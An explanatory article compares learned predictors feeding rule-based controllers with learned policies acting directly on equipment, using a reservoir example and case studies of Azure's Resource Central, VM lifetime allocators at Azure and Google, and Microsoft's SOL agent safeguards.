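# Learned predictors with separate controllers, compared with learned policies that act directly on critical infrastructure

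## Two ways to connect a learned model to equipment

Power grids, waterworks, chemical plants and data centres run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure a flow or a temperature, a computer calculates a correction, and a motor or a valve carries it out. Engineers have traditionally written the rule for calculating the correction. Some operators have recently added learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data.

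An operator can connect a learned model to equipment in two main ways. In the separated design, the model is a learned predictor, which outputs an estimate such as tomorrow's electricity load or the temperature of a server room in ten minutes. A conventional controller uses that estimate to issue commands, following written rules, a feedback formula or an explicit optimisation that engineers can inspect. In the direct design, the model is a learned policy, which takes measurements and issues commands to the equipment itself. The same kind of neural network can be used in either design. The choice affects how people find a fault, how far the fault spreads before something stops it, and how much an outsider can verify in advance.

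### What counts as critical infrastructure

The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines critical infrastructure as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that an essential service needs. Essential services are those crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment. A water pump and a rack of servers can both qualify if an essential service needs them. The United States lists 16 critical infrastructure sectors, from dams to financial services. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, all 16 contain OT, the computers and devices that measure and move physical equipment.

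Cloud platforms and data centres are fairly new to these lists. The EU directive's annex puts cloud computing and data centre providers in the same table as electricity distributors and drinking water suppliers. In September 2024 British ministers classed data centres as Critical National Infrastructure, the first new designation since space and defence in 2015. The UK government's announcement, *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, explains that these buildings hold health records and financial data, and it extends the status to the cloud operators that use them. It also cites that summer's CrowdStrike incident, which disrupted software at 60% of GP practices. A faulty security software update caused that outage, so it is better evidence of how much public services depend on computing than of any weakness in data centres.

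Legislators have since gone further. Singapore passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centres to hold licences (Lee, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*, 2026). A British bill would regulate standalone data centres with a computing load of at least 1 megawatt, and those that a firm runs only for itself with a load of at least 10 megawatts. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the bill's definition of a data centre service includes the electricity supply and cooling as well as the building. Cooling is relevant here because it is one of the systems over which operators have given learned models real control.

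### Control loops, setpoints and PID

A control loop has four parts: the process being controlled, a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a physical property of the process. The controller compares the measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and computes a command. The actuator, such as a valve, a breaker or a motor, carries out the command, which changes the process, and the sensor then measures the result. In a cloud platform, the actuator may be software that moves a customer's program from one server to another, but the loop has the same structure.

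NIST distinguishes three control configurations. An open loop follows fixed settings regardless of the output, like a boiler on a timer. A closed loop uses the measured output to correct itself. In manual mode, people do everything. Large plants also nest their loops, so that a slower supervisory loop calculates the setpoint for a faster one beneath it, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Nesting lets a learned model output setpoints for the existing controllers to hold, rather than operate the valves directly.

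Most of those existing controllers are of one type, the PID controller (for proportional, integral, derivative). Its command is the sum of three terms:

command = *a* × (error now) + *b* × (error added up over time) + *c* × (rate of change of the error)

Suppose a pump should deliver 200 cubic metres an hour and the meter reads 180, so the error is 20. If *a* is 0.5, the first term raises the pump speed by 10 percentage points. On its own, this term tends to leave the flow short of the target, because the extra speed shrinks as the error does. The second term corrects this by growing for as long as any error remains, even if the pump is worn and now needs a permanently higher speed. The third term extends the error's current trend in a straight line and reduces the correction when the error is shrinking fast, which limits overshoot.

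Åström and Hägglund (2019), control engineers at Lund University, point out that with the second (integral) term, a process that settles at all will settle at the setpoint, even if the process is nonlinear. A PID controller will hold a foolish setpoint just as accurately as a sensible one. Its formula has three adjustable numbers, which an engineer can write on a card. Åström and Hägglund guess that industry installs billions of control loops a year.

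### Predictors, policies and reinforcement learning

Engineers usually train a learned predictor with supervised learning. They collect past cases with known answers, such as five years of hourly water demand along with the weather and the day of the week, and adjust the model until its estimates are close to the recorded answers.

Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning (RL), which can train a program without anyone knowing the correct action. The program tries an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many trials, it shifts towards actions that led to higher total rewards. Some RL methods train the policy directly, while others train a model to estimate the value of each action, and the system then takes the action with the highest estimate. Engineers influence the system's behaviour mainly by choosing the reward and what the program can measure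 and do. Because trial and error on a town's water supply would be risky, much of this training takes place in a simulator or on recorded data.

Control theorists use "policy" more broadly. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, write it as

*u* = π(*y*, *r*)

where *y* is the measured output, *r* a reference such as a setpoint, *u* the input to the equipment and π the policy. A PID controller fits this formula with a little memory added, and so does a neural network with a million parameters. The contrast between the two designs is therefore about where π came from and whether a person can read it.

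The two approaches also differ in what engineers can prove about them. The tutorial compares families of methods by the guarantees they support. With a learned model of the equipment and a suitable conventional controller, engineers can often show that the system will stay stable or respect its limits. For RL without a model of the equipment, the tutorial lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic". Engineers can still add guarantees from outside, for instance with a filter that blocks unsafe commands. The proofs for the other families also hold only if the learned model's error stays within an assumed bound, and the tutorial warns that one common technique becomes overconfident when its assumptions about the form of the equation are wrong.

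### One reservoir, run both ways

To illustrate the difference, suppose a pumping station fills a town reservoir whose level must stay between 2 and 4 metres. Each metre of depth holds 1,000 cubic metres of water, and the pumps deliver at most 300 cubic metres an hour. Electricity is cheaper at night.

In the separated design, a learned predictor forecasts the town's demand over the next six hours. Once an hour, a written rule takes the present level, subtracts the fall that the forecast demand would cause with the pumps off, and starts the pumps if the result is below 2 metres. Regardless of the forecast, the rule also stops the pumps at 4 metres, and starts them at 2.3 metres and runs them until the level is back at 3 metres.

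In the direct design, a learned policy every five minutes receives the reservoir's level and outflow, the time and the electricity price, and outputs a pump speed between 0 and 100%. Its designers trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward that falls as the electricity bill rises and falls steeply when the level leaves the permitted range.

Suppose the outflow meter sticks overnight at 50 cubic metres an hour. At 5 a.m. the level is 3 metres and the town is actually drawing 250 cubic metres an hour.

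Given the bad reading, the predictor forecasts 300 cubic metres over six hours instead of the correct 1,500. The rule computes 3.0 − 0.3 = 2.7 metres and leaves the pumps off. With a correct forecast, it would have computed 1.5 metres and started them. The level drops by 25 centimetres an hour and reaches 2.3 metres at 7:48, when the line that ignores the forecast starts the pumps. The town pays the daytime price for electricity, but nobody loses water. Afterwards, an engineer sees in the log that the six-hour forecast was 300 cubic metres while the reservoir was losing 250 an hour, and goes to check the meter.

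Given the same reading, the policy outputs a speed of 0%. Its outputs over the next few hours are hard to predict, because the simulator may never have produced a level that falls quickly while the outflow reads 50. The policy might well raise the speed at 2.6 metres, sooner than the written rule would have, since the level is among its inputs. It might also stay at zero, in which case the reservoir leaves its permitted range at 9 a.m. Engineers can't tell which by reading the policy. They have to think of that combination and run the policy on it. Afterwards, the log contains only the four inputs and the output of zero. An engineer can replay the inputs, changing one at a time, and discover that the outflow reading drove the result, but the log contains no expected demand to compare with actual demand.

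The separated design did better here because its backstop, the written rule, used a different sensor from the one that failed. Had the level sensor stuck at 3 metres, the rule would have detected the problem no better than the policy. The outcome also depended on the margin. If the town had been drawing 400 cubic metres an hour at 7:48, the level would have kept falling by 10 centimetres an hour with the pumps at full speed, using up the 30-centimetre margin in three hours. An engineer could add the same 2.3-metre limit to the direct design, so some of the apparent benefit of separation comes from having a simple backstop.

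### Degrees of authority

That last possibility shows why it helps to ask how much authority a model has, along with what it outputs. There are roughly four degrees:

- Forecast only. The model estimates demand, and a written rule starts the pumps.
- Advice to an operator. The model proposes "start pump 2 at 5 a.m." on a screen, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal.
- Action after a check. The model's command goes to the pump if it passes a test, for example that the level is above 2.3 metres. Otherwise a simple trusted controller takes over, an arrangement known as runtime assurance.
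- Unchecked action. Whatever speed the model outputs, the pump runs at that speed.

Advice is the least stable of the four. A person who has time and can see the level for themselves can check the model's proposals, but someone who has accepted the last 500 and has ten seconds for the next is closer to a formality, and the system then works much as if the model acted alone. NIST regards human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations, but also observes that people may be unable to meet the speed and consistency that some processes demand. These two points conflict most in fast loops, where a plant cannot wait for a person to respond.

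Real systems mix the degrees. A plant may feed a learned forecast to a learned policy, which outputs a setpoint that a PID controller then holds within limits set by an engineer. This still counts as a direct design, since the learned output reaches the equipment through the PID controller, but it is much less direct than a network that moves the valve itself. Schoellig and colleagues describe several other mixtures. Learning can tune the three gains of a PID controller without changing its structure. A network can imitate an optimising controller, so that the plant runs the network in place of a controller that engineers could inspect. A learned model can also sit inside model-predictive control (MPC), which picks actions by optimising over a forecast.

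The separation between predictor and controller can also be weaker than the diagram suggests. If a written rule sets a pump's flow equal to the forecast demand, the system nominally has a conventional controller, but the rule adds nothing to the forecast, and a forecast of zero stops the pump. Much the same happens when a trained model scores every available action and a one-line rule picks the highest score. "Predictor" and "policy" are therefore the ends of a range, and a system's place on it depends on how much its human-readable control logic can limit the effect of a bad model output.

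### Four questions to ask of any such system

*When something goes wrong, can an engineer find the part that caused it?* An audit trail is evidence that they can. It should store the inputs, the model's output, the model version and the rule that fired, so that a person can reconstruct the decision. An account of a real fault, including how long the engineers took to locate it, is stronger evidence than a designer's assurance that a modular system is easy to debug, though such accounts are rarer than assurances.

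*How does the system handle the effects of its own outputs?* A closed loop is meant to react to its own results, but this causes trouble when those results also become training data. If the reservoir runs low, pressure drops, the taps deliver less, and the meter records a lower demand than people wanted. A predictor that trains on this record will forecast too little demand next month, so the pumps will run less and the reservoir will run low again. Separating the predictor from the controller does not remove this feedback, but it leaves a forecast that someone can compare with outside information. A learned policy has a related problem because, once in service, it produces data mainly from the conditions its own actions create. If it always keeps the reservoir full, it produces no new data about a nearly empty one. Useful evidence includes what data the operator retrains on, how often, and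 whether anyone has compared results with periods under a different controller.

A failure can spread from one system to others even without a learned model. In a power grid example from NIST, a fault in a microwave communications network cuts off monitoring and control, a large generator goes offline, and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance cascades into a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment plants. Learned models add another way for failures to spread, because many sites can share one model. A faulty update to a shared model can disrupt fifty reservoirs on the same morning, whereas fifty separate meters will rarely fail together. Judging how well a design contains failures requires knowing the hard limits on each output, how many sites share a model, whether updates go out in stages, and whether the backstop depends on the same sensors and network as the part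 it guards. The best evidence is a test in which engineers deliberately fed in wrong outputs and recorded what the equipment did.

An auditor can check a conventional controller by reading its rule and recomputing a command by hand from a logged input. This isn't practical for a learned model of either kind, so the auditor depends on test results, simulations and replayed logs. A predictor's forecasts can also be compared with what happened. If it forecasts 300 cubic metres, a working meter shows the actual volume six hours later, so anyone with the records can score a year of forecasts. A policy's commands can't be scored this way, because to call a pump speed of 40% wrong, the auditor has to argue about what would have happened at another speed, such as 60%.

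## Microsoft Azure: predictions served to rule-based managers

A cloud provider rents out virtual machines (VMs), simulated computers that share physical servers. When a customer requests one from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, a program called the scheduler has less than a tenth of a second to choose a server for it. Other programs later decide whether to move the VM to a different server, when to take the server out for repair, and which VMs to slow down if a circuit nears its power limit. Microsoft's engineers call these programs resource managers. Information about how long a VM will run and how heavily it will be used could improve these decisions, but customers don't provide it.

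Resource Central, a service inside Azure, predicts how customers' virtual machines will behave and leaves the decisions to rule-based managers. *Resource Central* (Cortez, Bonde and colleagues, 2017) introduced the service along with a study of how Azure's customers behave. *Toward ML-Centric Cloud Platforms* (Bianchini, Fontoura and colleagues, 2020) explained the choice to build a predictor and the lessons from running it. Microsoft has deployed Resource Central in all of Azure's computing clusters, the groups of servers that Azure manages together.

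### How a manager gets a prediction

Resource Central trains its models offline, once a day. It collects records from every server and VM, cleans them, and computes summaries for each customer account, such as the share of the account's past VMs that ran only briefly. It then trains the models, runs sanity checks and publishes the models to storage. The records are low-level measurements like processor use, because Microsoft can rarely see how well a customer's application is performing.

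Most of the models are gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree puts a case through a series of checks, such as whether the account is a test account or whether the VM is large, and ends in an estimate. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each trained to reduce the error the earlier ones left, and adds up their outputs. A person can easily follow a single tree, but hundreds together are much harder to read.

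When a manager needs a prediction, it sends the name of a model and some facts about the VM. It gets back a bucket, such as "average processor use between 25% and 49%". Bianchini and colleagues found that predicting a bucket was more accurate than predicting a number and then sorting it into a bucket, because a few exceptionally large deployments made the numerical models less accurate. If a manager needs a number, it can use the top, middle or bottom of the bucket. To avoid overloading a server, a scheduler would use the top.

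Each bucket comes with a confidence score. The manager may ignore a prediction with a low score, or stop waiting for one if the service is slow or seems to be malfunctioning. Every manager therefore needs a way to decide without a prediction, usually the rule it used before.

### Predictions against actions

Bianchini and colleagues also considered letting a model choose the action itself, such as moving a particular VM or giving it more memory. They objected mainly that the resulting policy would be harder for engineers to understand. Azure's managers mostly follow written rules, and a prediction can be added to a rule as one more condition. For example, a rule might place a VM on certain servers if its expected lifetime is short. Engineers can read that rule, change it and run it again on the same inputs. In the team's experience, this made policies easier to debug and their results easier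 to reproduce.

One prediction can also serve several managers. A VM's expected lifetime helps the scheduler choose a server and helps the repair system decide whether to move the VM off a failing server or wait for it to finish. If learned policies chose the actions instead, each action would be useful to only one manager, so every manager would need its own trained model and a safe, efficient way for that model to try actions.

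The team also expects predictions to cause fewer harmful feedback loops, but reports no experiment on this. The claim is plausible for VM lifetimes, because the customer usually decides when to stop a VM and the choice of server has little effect on that decision. It is less convincing for processor use, because a crowded server can lower the recorded use, much as low pressure lowered the recorded water demand in the reservoir example.

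Learning to choose actions directly can also have advantages. A model that does this can adapt to the workloads and hardware it encounters, while a hand-written rule for a whole platform may be more general than any one cluster needs. A predictor also needs labels, the known answers to its past cases, and these may be impractical to collect for decisions that a server must make itself, quickly and from fine-grained performance data. A model that learns by acting may then be the only option. SOL, a later Microsoft framework for learning agents on individual servers, is meant for decisions of this kind.

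A predictor's performance therefore depends heavily on whether labels are available. The platform gets labels for VM lifetimes automatically, because it tracks every VM start and stop. Resource Central's record comes largely from problems like this, so it provides little evidence of how well a predictor would perform where nobody can supply correct labels.

### Accuracy and early results

The team trained the models on the first three weeks of a month of data on all Azure VMs and tested them on the fourth. It compared the boosted trees with two rules of thumb and a simpler statistical model. The ranges below cover several predicted quantities. The boosted trees did worst on lifetime and best on blackout time, the period for which a VM is unavailable while it moves between servers.

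| Method | How it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | Combines many features of the VM and the customer | 74–87% |
| Logistic regression | Uses the same features in a simpler formula | 62–80% |
| Most recent bucket | Repeats what happened last time | 54–81% |
| Most popular bucket | Repeats what has happened most often | 42–78% |

At 74% accuracy, about one lifetime prediction in four was for the wrong bucket. The team got better results by dropping predictions with a confidence score below 60%. Precision (the share of the remaining predictions that were right) then ranged from 84% for lifetime to 90% for blackout time and average processor use, but the manager gets no usable answer for some VMs. Accuracy also varied widely between groups. Among Microsoft's own VMs, lifetime predictions were right 82% of the time for production machines and 64% for the rest, so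 a manager that handles mostly test machines would be relying on a much weaker predictor than the overall figure suggests.

By March 2019 the managers were sending Resource Central about 1.5 billion queries a day. One of the first to use it was the defragmenter, which moves VMs together to free enough space on individual servers for large VMs. It uses predictions of a VM's lifetime, to avoid moving one that is about to stop, and of its blackout time, to avoid long interruptions for customers. Between October 2018 and March 2019 the predictions supported tens of thousands of moves, which kept open to new VMs more than 200 clusters that Azure would otherwise have treated as full. This result comes from real operation, but crediting the predictions with the whole effect may overstate their contribution, because a defragmenter using simpler rules might also have kept some of those clusters open.

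Providers sometimes sell more processor capacity than a server has, expecting that customers won't all use theirs at once. In a simulation, a scheduler with predictions of processor use fitted in more VMs and ran out of physical resources one-sixth as often as a scheduler that also oversold but ignored expected use. The second scheduler is a weak baseline, because overselling without any estimate of use is bound to overload some servers.

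### Tracing a wrong prediction

Suppose that under rule 12, a scheduler places a VM on a server due for maintenance this evening if the VM's predicted lifetime is under two hours and the score is at least 0.6. Short-lived VMs will be gone by then, so the server can do useful work until the maintenance starts.

At 2 p.m. a customer who has only run brief tests requests a VM. Resource Central returns "under two hours" with a score of 0.91, and rule 12 places the VM on server 17. This time the customer has started a database. The VM is still running at 8 p.m., so Azure has to either interrupt it briefly to move it or postpone the maintenance.

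An engineer looks up the 2 p.m. entry in the log. It contains the model's version, the prediction, the score, the rule number, the server, and the inputs, including that 98% of this customer's earlier VMs stopped within two hours. The engineer checks rule 12 first. Both conditions held, so the rule worked as its author intended and the prediction was wrong.

That does not show whether anything is broken. If the scores are well calibrated, about nine in a hundred predictions with a score of 0.91 will be wrong. The engineer collects all such predictions from the past week and compares them with what happened. If 9% were wrong, this was an expected error, and the team can accept it or raise the threshold in rule 12 without changing the model. If 40% were wrong, the model or its data has a fault. The engineer might then count the customer's past VMs directly, find that only 30% of them stopped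 within two hours, and conclude that the daily summary job has been using old data.

The search is only this quick if the log keeps all those fields and the inputs still mean what they used to. Bianchini and colleagues warn that when predictions suddenly get worse, retraining on recent data may not help, because an input may have changed meaning or disappeared. They list debugging as an open problem, especially for neural networks tightly integrated with a manager. Their statement that separation makes debugging easier is also a judgement from experience, and they don't report the number of faults or the hours spent finding them.

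### Waiting for the right answer

A lifetime prediction also cannot be fully checked until the VM stops, which may take weeks. Short-lived VMs stop sooner, so they are overrepresented in recent complete records. A model trained only on VMs that started and stopped within the past few days would learn that almost all VMs are short-lived.

The effect of a manager's decision is hard to measure. A scheduler that places a large group of VMs may slow down work on many servers, but other VMs start and stop on those servers all the time, so isolating the effect of one placement takes a great deal of data. This favours a predictor that learns offline from slowly changing customer habits over a policy that needs quick feedback on its actions.

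Offline learning does not suit every manager. The team found one that needed its model to update continuously, so that each prediction would account for the effect of the previous one. For example, a model might correctly predict which server will be least busy, but if a scheduler then sends twenty VMs there before the model next updates, the prediction would no longer be correct. Such cases seemed rare, so the team kept its daily training and did not meet that manager's need.

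### The 2023 allocator: a prediction with limited influence

Azure later made more ambitious use of VM lifetimes in scheduling. *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (Barbalho, Kovaleski et al., 2023) describes a new version of Azure's allocator, the service that places VMs on servers. VM lifetimes vary widely, with a median of about 16 minutes and an average of more than a day.

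They give an example of why this matters, shown here with ten VMs per server. VMs arrive in groups of nine short-lived and one long-lived, and each group fills a server, until ten servers are full. Once the short-lived VMs stop, each server is running a single VM at a tenth of its capacity. An allocator given the lifetimes in advance would have put the ten long-lived VMs on one server, and the other nine servers would now be empty.

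Azure's model predicts only whether a VM will run for more than two hours. A binary prediction is more robust to error than a detailed one, and this one can be checked after at most two hours, even if the VM goes on to run for a month.

Azure's allocator applies many rules in turn, and each one narrows the list of candidate servers. The rule that uses the prediction is a variation on best fit, which prefers the server that the new VM would fill most completely. This rule groups servers into a few buckets by score and treats those in the same bucket as equal, so that later rules still have some choice. It uses three buckets for VMs predicted to be short-lived and five for those predicted to be long-lived.

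Suppose two servers score 70 and 95 out of 100. With three equal buckets, both fall in the top one, and a later rule chooses between them. With five, only the server at 95 is in the top bucket, so it is chosen. The prediction determines how strict the packing rule is but doesn't select a server directly, so a wrong prediction does correspondingly little harm.

If the allocator treats every VM as short-lived, the new rule becomes identical to the old one, so the allocator falls back to "short-lived" when a prediction arrives too late. To guard against bad data, it also treats all requests as short-lived for a while if the model has classed more than about half of the requests in the last ten minutes as long-lived, because too many strict choices would leave almost no options for the later rules. This safeguard affects fewer than 1% of requests.

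Azure rolls out new models to its zones in stages, which takes up to three days. If a model fails validation, engineers investigate and the zones return to the previous model. The system also logs every prediction and periodically compares it with the VM's actual lifetime, so an auditor can score the predictions from the log.

Barbalho and colleagues tested several alternatives in a simulation that replayed real requests:

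- With perfect knowledge of lifetimes, a rule that matched long-lived VMs with long-lived servers packed them about 3.6% more densely than best fit.
- With the real model's errors, a two-class version of that rule gained about 1.5% over the old production rule.
- A version with more lifetime classes gained almost nothing, and would have needed a precision of about 97% to come out ahead.
- The rule that Azure deployed gained 0.6%, but its gain stayed steady whether the predictions were good or poor.

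Azure gave up more than half of the available gain for that steadiness. At this scale, cloud providers value one percentage point at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Both rules keep the predictor separate from the controller, so the loss came from limiting how much the rule depended on the prediction.

In production, 99.2% of requests received a prediction in time. Over three months in ten clusters, the servers chosen for long-lived VMs were on average 2% more densely packed. The team picked this measure because changes in customer demand do not distort it much. However, it covers only the placement of long-lived VMs, so the saving across all servers could be smaller.

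### Google's allocator revises its predictions

A prediction that the allocator makes once, when a VM starts, has a weakness that grows with the number of VMs on a server. Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024), in *LAVA*, an account of Google's approach, put numbers on it. Suppose a model wrongly classes a long-lived VM as short-lived only 1% of the time. If the scheduler places 70 supposedly short-lived VMs on a server over time, the chance that at least one is long-lived is

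1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.505

or slightly more than half. One such VM is enough to keep the whole server occupied. If the scheduler trusts the original prediction, it will go on assuming that the server is about to become empty.

Google's answer is to predict again while the VM runs. The model takes the time that a VM has already been running, *T*ᵤ, as an additional input and estimates the expected remaining time, *T*ᵣ:

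E(*T*ᵣ | *T*ᵤ)

Suppose that 90% of a certain kind of VM run for one day and 10% run for seven. At the start, the expected lifetime is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 days, which is wrong for every one of them. After two days, the one-day VMs have all stopped, so any VM still running must have five days left. In one of Google's distributions, the expected lifetime at the start was 0.2 days. After a day of running, the expected remaining time was 4 days, and after a week it was 10 days. Updating the estimate as a VM runs also eases the problem of delayed feedback, because the system can learn from the fact that a VM is still running before it stops.

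The model is again a set of gradient-boosted trees. Google first tried a lookup table of survival curves, which was easy to read but less accurate and took up more space. Google's production engineers would accept only a model they could interpret and explain, and boosted trees were the best compromise the team found.

Ling and colleagues built several scheduling rules on these predictions. One of them, NILAS, has been in production since early 2024. It gives preference to servers whose existing VMs are predicted to stop at about the same time as the new VM or later. Google's scheduler, Borg, ranks servers by a list of criteria in strict order of priority, and NILAS is near the bottom, just above the packing score, so it acts almost as a tie-breaker. A wrong prediction can't override a more important criterion, such as spreading a customer's VMs so that a single fault doesn't stop them all.

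NILAS can still have its own feedback problem. When a VM outlasts its prediction, NILAS moves the server's expected finishing time later. The server then appears suitable for longer-lived VMs, some of which also outlast their predictions and push the finishing time back again. In the worst case, the server never empties. The algorithm that gives *LAVA* its name addresses this by filling the gaps on a server with VMs whose predicted lifetimes are at least ten times shorter, so that even a poor prediction is unlikely to keep the server occupied for longer. Each server also has a deadline. If it passes, a written rule moves the server into a longer-lifetime class, on the assumption that a prediction was wrong.

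Google measured success by the share of servers that were completely empty, which it can use for large VMs or switch to low power. NILAS raised that share by between 2.3 and 9.2 percentage points in five production pilots, and by about 4 points across the fleet for one family of VMs. Three of the pilots split the servers in half and applied the new rule to only one half. The evidence for the more elaborate LAVA algorithm comes from a simulation of 24 server pools, in which it gained 6.5 points, compared with 6.1 for NILAS and 5.0 for Google's reconstruction of Azure's two-class rule. Google ran that comparison on its own data with its own model, so it is better evidence for the value of revising predictions at Google than for how the two companies rank.

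Azure runs its models on separate servers, and a prediction that isn't already cached typically takes 7 milliseconds. Google compiled its model into Borg itself, where a prediction takes about 9 microseconds, fast enough to repeat for every VM on a candidate server. Google also wanted to avoid a circular dependency, since separate prediction servers would themselves have run on Borg.

Placing the model inside the scheduler keeps the separated design, because the model still outputs a lifetime and a written rule still decides what to do with it. Engineers can log and check both. Where the model runs does affect how failures spread. Google uses one model for its entire global fleet and releases each new version along with Borg, so the model goes through the same gradual rollout as any other code change. An independent update to a shared model could have bypassed that rollout.

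Ling and colleagues also report that in one of the first deployments, Borg was calling the model incorrectly. The engineers found the bug with monitoring they had added for the rollout, which tracked, among other things, how often the lifetime score decided a placement. The model itself was fine. The error was in the connection between the model and the rule, which a separated design adds and someone has to monitor.

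### Developments in 2025 and 2026

*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, October 2025) presented continuous re-prediction to a general audience, and the idea no longer looks experimental. How well it would transfer to other clouds is less certain. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025) covers a business software company's cloud, where VMs tend to run for much longer and compete persistently for resources. Lifetimes there varied widely among VMs of the same size, so size was a poor predictor of lifetime, whereas Google had found it one of the more useful inputs. A provider would need to train and test a model on data from its own customers.

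According to *CLOUDADV* (2026), commercial services that recommend a VM size, including Microsoft's Azure Advisor, apply simple percentile rules to a fixed period of past use and don't forecast. *CLOUDADV* proposes long-range forecasts that an engineer reviews before anyone acts on them. Microsoft has extended its own project to cover manual intervention by non-experts when the learned part fails, and has been exploring large language models for that work.

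Azure's cautious 2023 rule seems to have lasted. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025), which Microsoft Research lists among its publications, describes an allocator that still uses the three-or-five-bucket rule and the two-hour threshold, although Barbalho and colleagues had expected to move to the more ambitious version. The allocator now also uses a second model, which predicts whether a VM will use 65% or more of its processor capacity, to estimate how many cores the VM will consume. An error here can do more damage than a wrong lifetime prediction. If the model predicts light use for a VM that turns out to be busy, the allocator will treat the server as having room when it doesn't.

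The paper describes SANJESH, a tool that answers questions about how the allocator performs as a whole. It is useful because both models can be wrong about the same VM. If they predict a short life and light use for a VM that then runs at full load for a month, the allocator packs it loosely and reserves too little for it, and both mistakes last the whole month. Separate accuracy figures for the two models would not show how often that happens.

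## Cloud agents and schedulers that act on their own

Resource Central's daily training and networked predictions are too slow for some decisions inside a server. A program that lends out idle processor cores may need to reassign them every 25 milliseconds, and a prediction from a remote service could be out of date when it arrives. Programs like this have to learn and act immediately on the server itself.

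Other cloud systems give a learned model direct control for different reasons. Researchers have trained schedulers by reinforcement learning, hoping to beat hand-written rules, and companies now let language models, the technology behind chatbots, run commands with an engineer's permissions. The evidence on the programs on servers comes from deliberate fault tests, the evidence on schedulers from simulations, and the evidence on language models from disputed incident reports.

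### SOL: agents that learn on each server

In cloud operations, an agent is a program that does one narrow job on a server, such as watching for disk errors or limiting power use. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) counted 77 agents in Azure and judged that 35% belonged to classes that could benefit from learning. None of them learned on the server at the time. Sending the data elsewhere isn't practical for many of these jobs. For example, scanning the memory of one medium-sized VM every 300 milliseconds produces about 100 megabytes of records a minute.

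Microsoft can test Resource Central's models before publishing them because it trains them centrally. That protection is lost when a model learns on the server from whatever VM is running, because the model doesn't exist until it is in service. SOL, a framework for writing agents that learn this way, therefore assumes that some models will be bad and limits the harm they can do.

SOL divides each agent into two parts. The model part collects measurements, updates the model and puts each prediction in a queue with an expiry time. The acting part takes predictions from the queue and changes the server's settings. The two run as separate loops because customers' work has priority over agents, and the server may delay the slow, demanding model part without warning. The acting part can still run, and if it has no fresh prediction by its deadline, it takes a cautious action the developer chose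 in advance.

This looks like a separated design, but whether it is one depends on the agent. The team built three:

- SmartHarvest predicts how many processor cores the customers' VMs will need in the next 25 milliseconds, and lends the rest to another VM. This is a learned predictor with a simple rule.
- SmartOverclock decides when to run a VM's cores faster than normal. Reinforcement learning picks the frequency every second, so the "prediction" in the queue is already a choice of action. This is a learned policy with checks around it.
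- SmartMemory learns how often to scan each region of memory, and uses the scans to decide which data to keep in fast memory and which to move to a slower, cheaper kind. It falls between the other two.

SOL puts the same safeguards around all three. To test them, the team broke the agents on purpose on a single server.

### Four kinds of failure

A misconfigured driver can produce impossible readings, and a model will usually go on learning from them. SOL requires the developer to write a test that every reading must pass. SmartOverclock counts the instructions the processor completes each second to measure whether a higher frequency helps, and it rejects any count the processor could not physically reach. When the team corrupted 5% of the readings, performance fell by 17% without this test and stayed at its best level with it. The test would not catch a counter stuck at a plausible number,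 like the outflow meter in the reservoir example.

SmartHarvest's own actions cause a subtler data problem. Suppose it leaves a VM with five of its eight cores and the VM uses all five. The recorded demand is five, although the VM might have used seven. A model trained on this record will lend out too many cores next time, which is the same kind of feedback loop as in the reservoir example. SmartHarvest therefore discards all data from periods when a VM used every core it had. The 99th-percentile delay for the customer's requests rose by as much as 40% without this rule, but by well below the 10% that the designers consider acceptable when the rule was in place.

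Good data doesn't guarantee a good model, so each agent also has to score its model regularly. SmartOverclock compares the reward it has received from overclocking over the last ten rounds with the reward it would expect at the normal frequency. If the reward from overclocking is too far below the expected reward, SOL withholds the model's choices and the processor stays at its normal frequency. The model continues to learn in the meantime, and SOL uses it again once its score recovers. One test forced the model to always choose the highest frequency. For a program that spent its time waiting for the disk, and so gained nothing from a faster processor, power use rose by 268% without the safeguard and by 18% with it. The broken agent performed well on a different program that did benefit from the extra speed, so its results would have revealed the fault only if that program's needs had changed.

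A correct prediction can also arrive too late. The team stalled the model for 30 seconds just as a VM finished a batch of work, so the last instruction was to overclock a VM that was now idle. A version of the agent that waited for the next prediction used 36% more power. SOL's version stopped waiting after 5 seconds and returned the VM to its normal frequency, limiting the increase to 3%. SmartHarvest waits only a tenth of a second for a prediction before returning every borrowed core. When its model stalled for one second, customers' delays rose by up to 30% if the agent waited, and SOL's version reduced that effect by up to two-thirds.

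The last safeguard measures harm to customers without checking the model. SmartHarvest tracks how long a customer's virtual cores wait for physical ones, and returns all the cores if the wait is too long. This covers causes that nobody anticipated, but only after the harm has begun. SmartMemory's test shows why the earlier checks are still useful. The test alternated 150 seconds of heavy work with 80 seconds of sleep, a pattern that is hard for the agent to learn. The target was to keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. Without safeguards, the agent met the target 66% of the time. The last safeguard alone corrected brief lapses immediately, but took several minutes to recover when the model stayed inaccurate. With the check on the model as well, the agent avoided that longer lapse and met the target 90% of the time.

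### How far the SOL results go

In these tests, the designers chose faults that matched their safeguards and mostly introduced the faults one at a time. Agents on different servers learn independently, so a model that goes wrong because of one unusual VM affects only that server. But a driver update that changes the meaning of a counter could affect every server that installs it, and all of those servers would rely on the same check to detect the problem.

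The safeguards add little code. The original SmartHarvest had 1,900 lines, and the SOL version, which has the full set of safeguards, has 1,990. Learning can also save power. In one test of SmartOverclock, running permanently at the highest frequency used twice as much power as letting the agent choose the frequency, and was only 13% faster.

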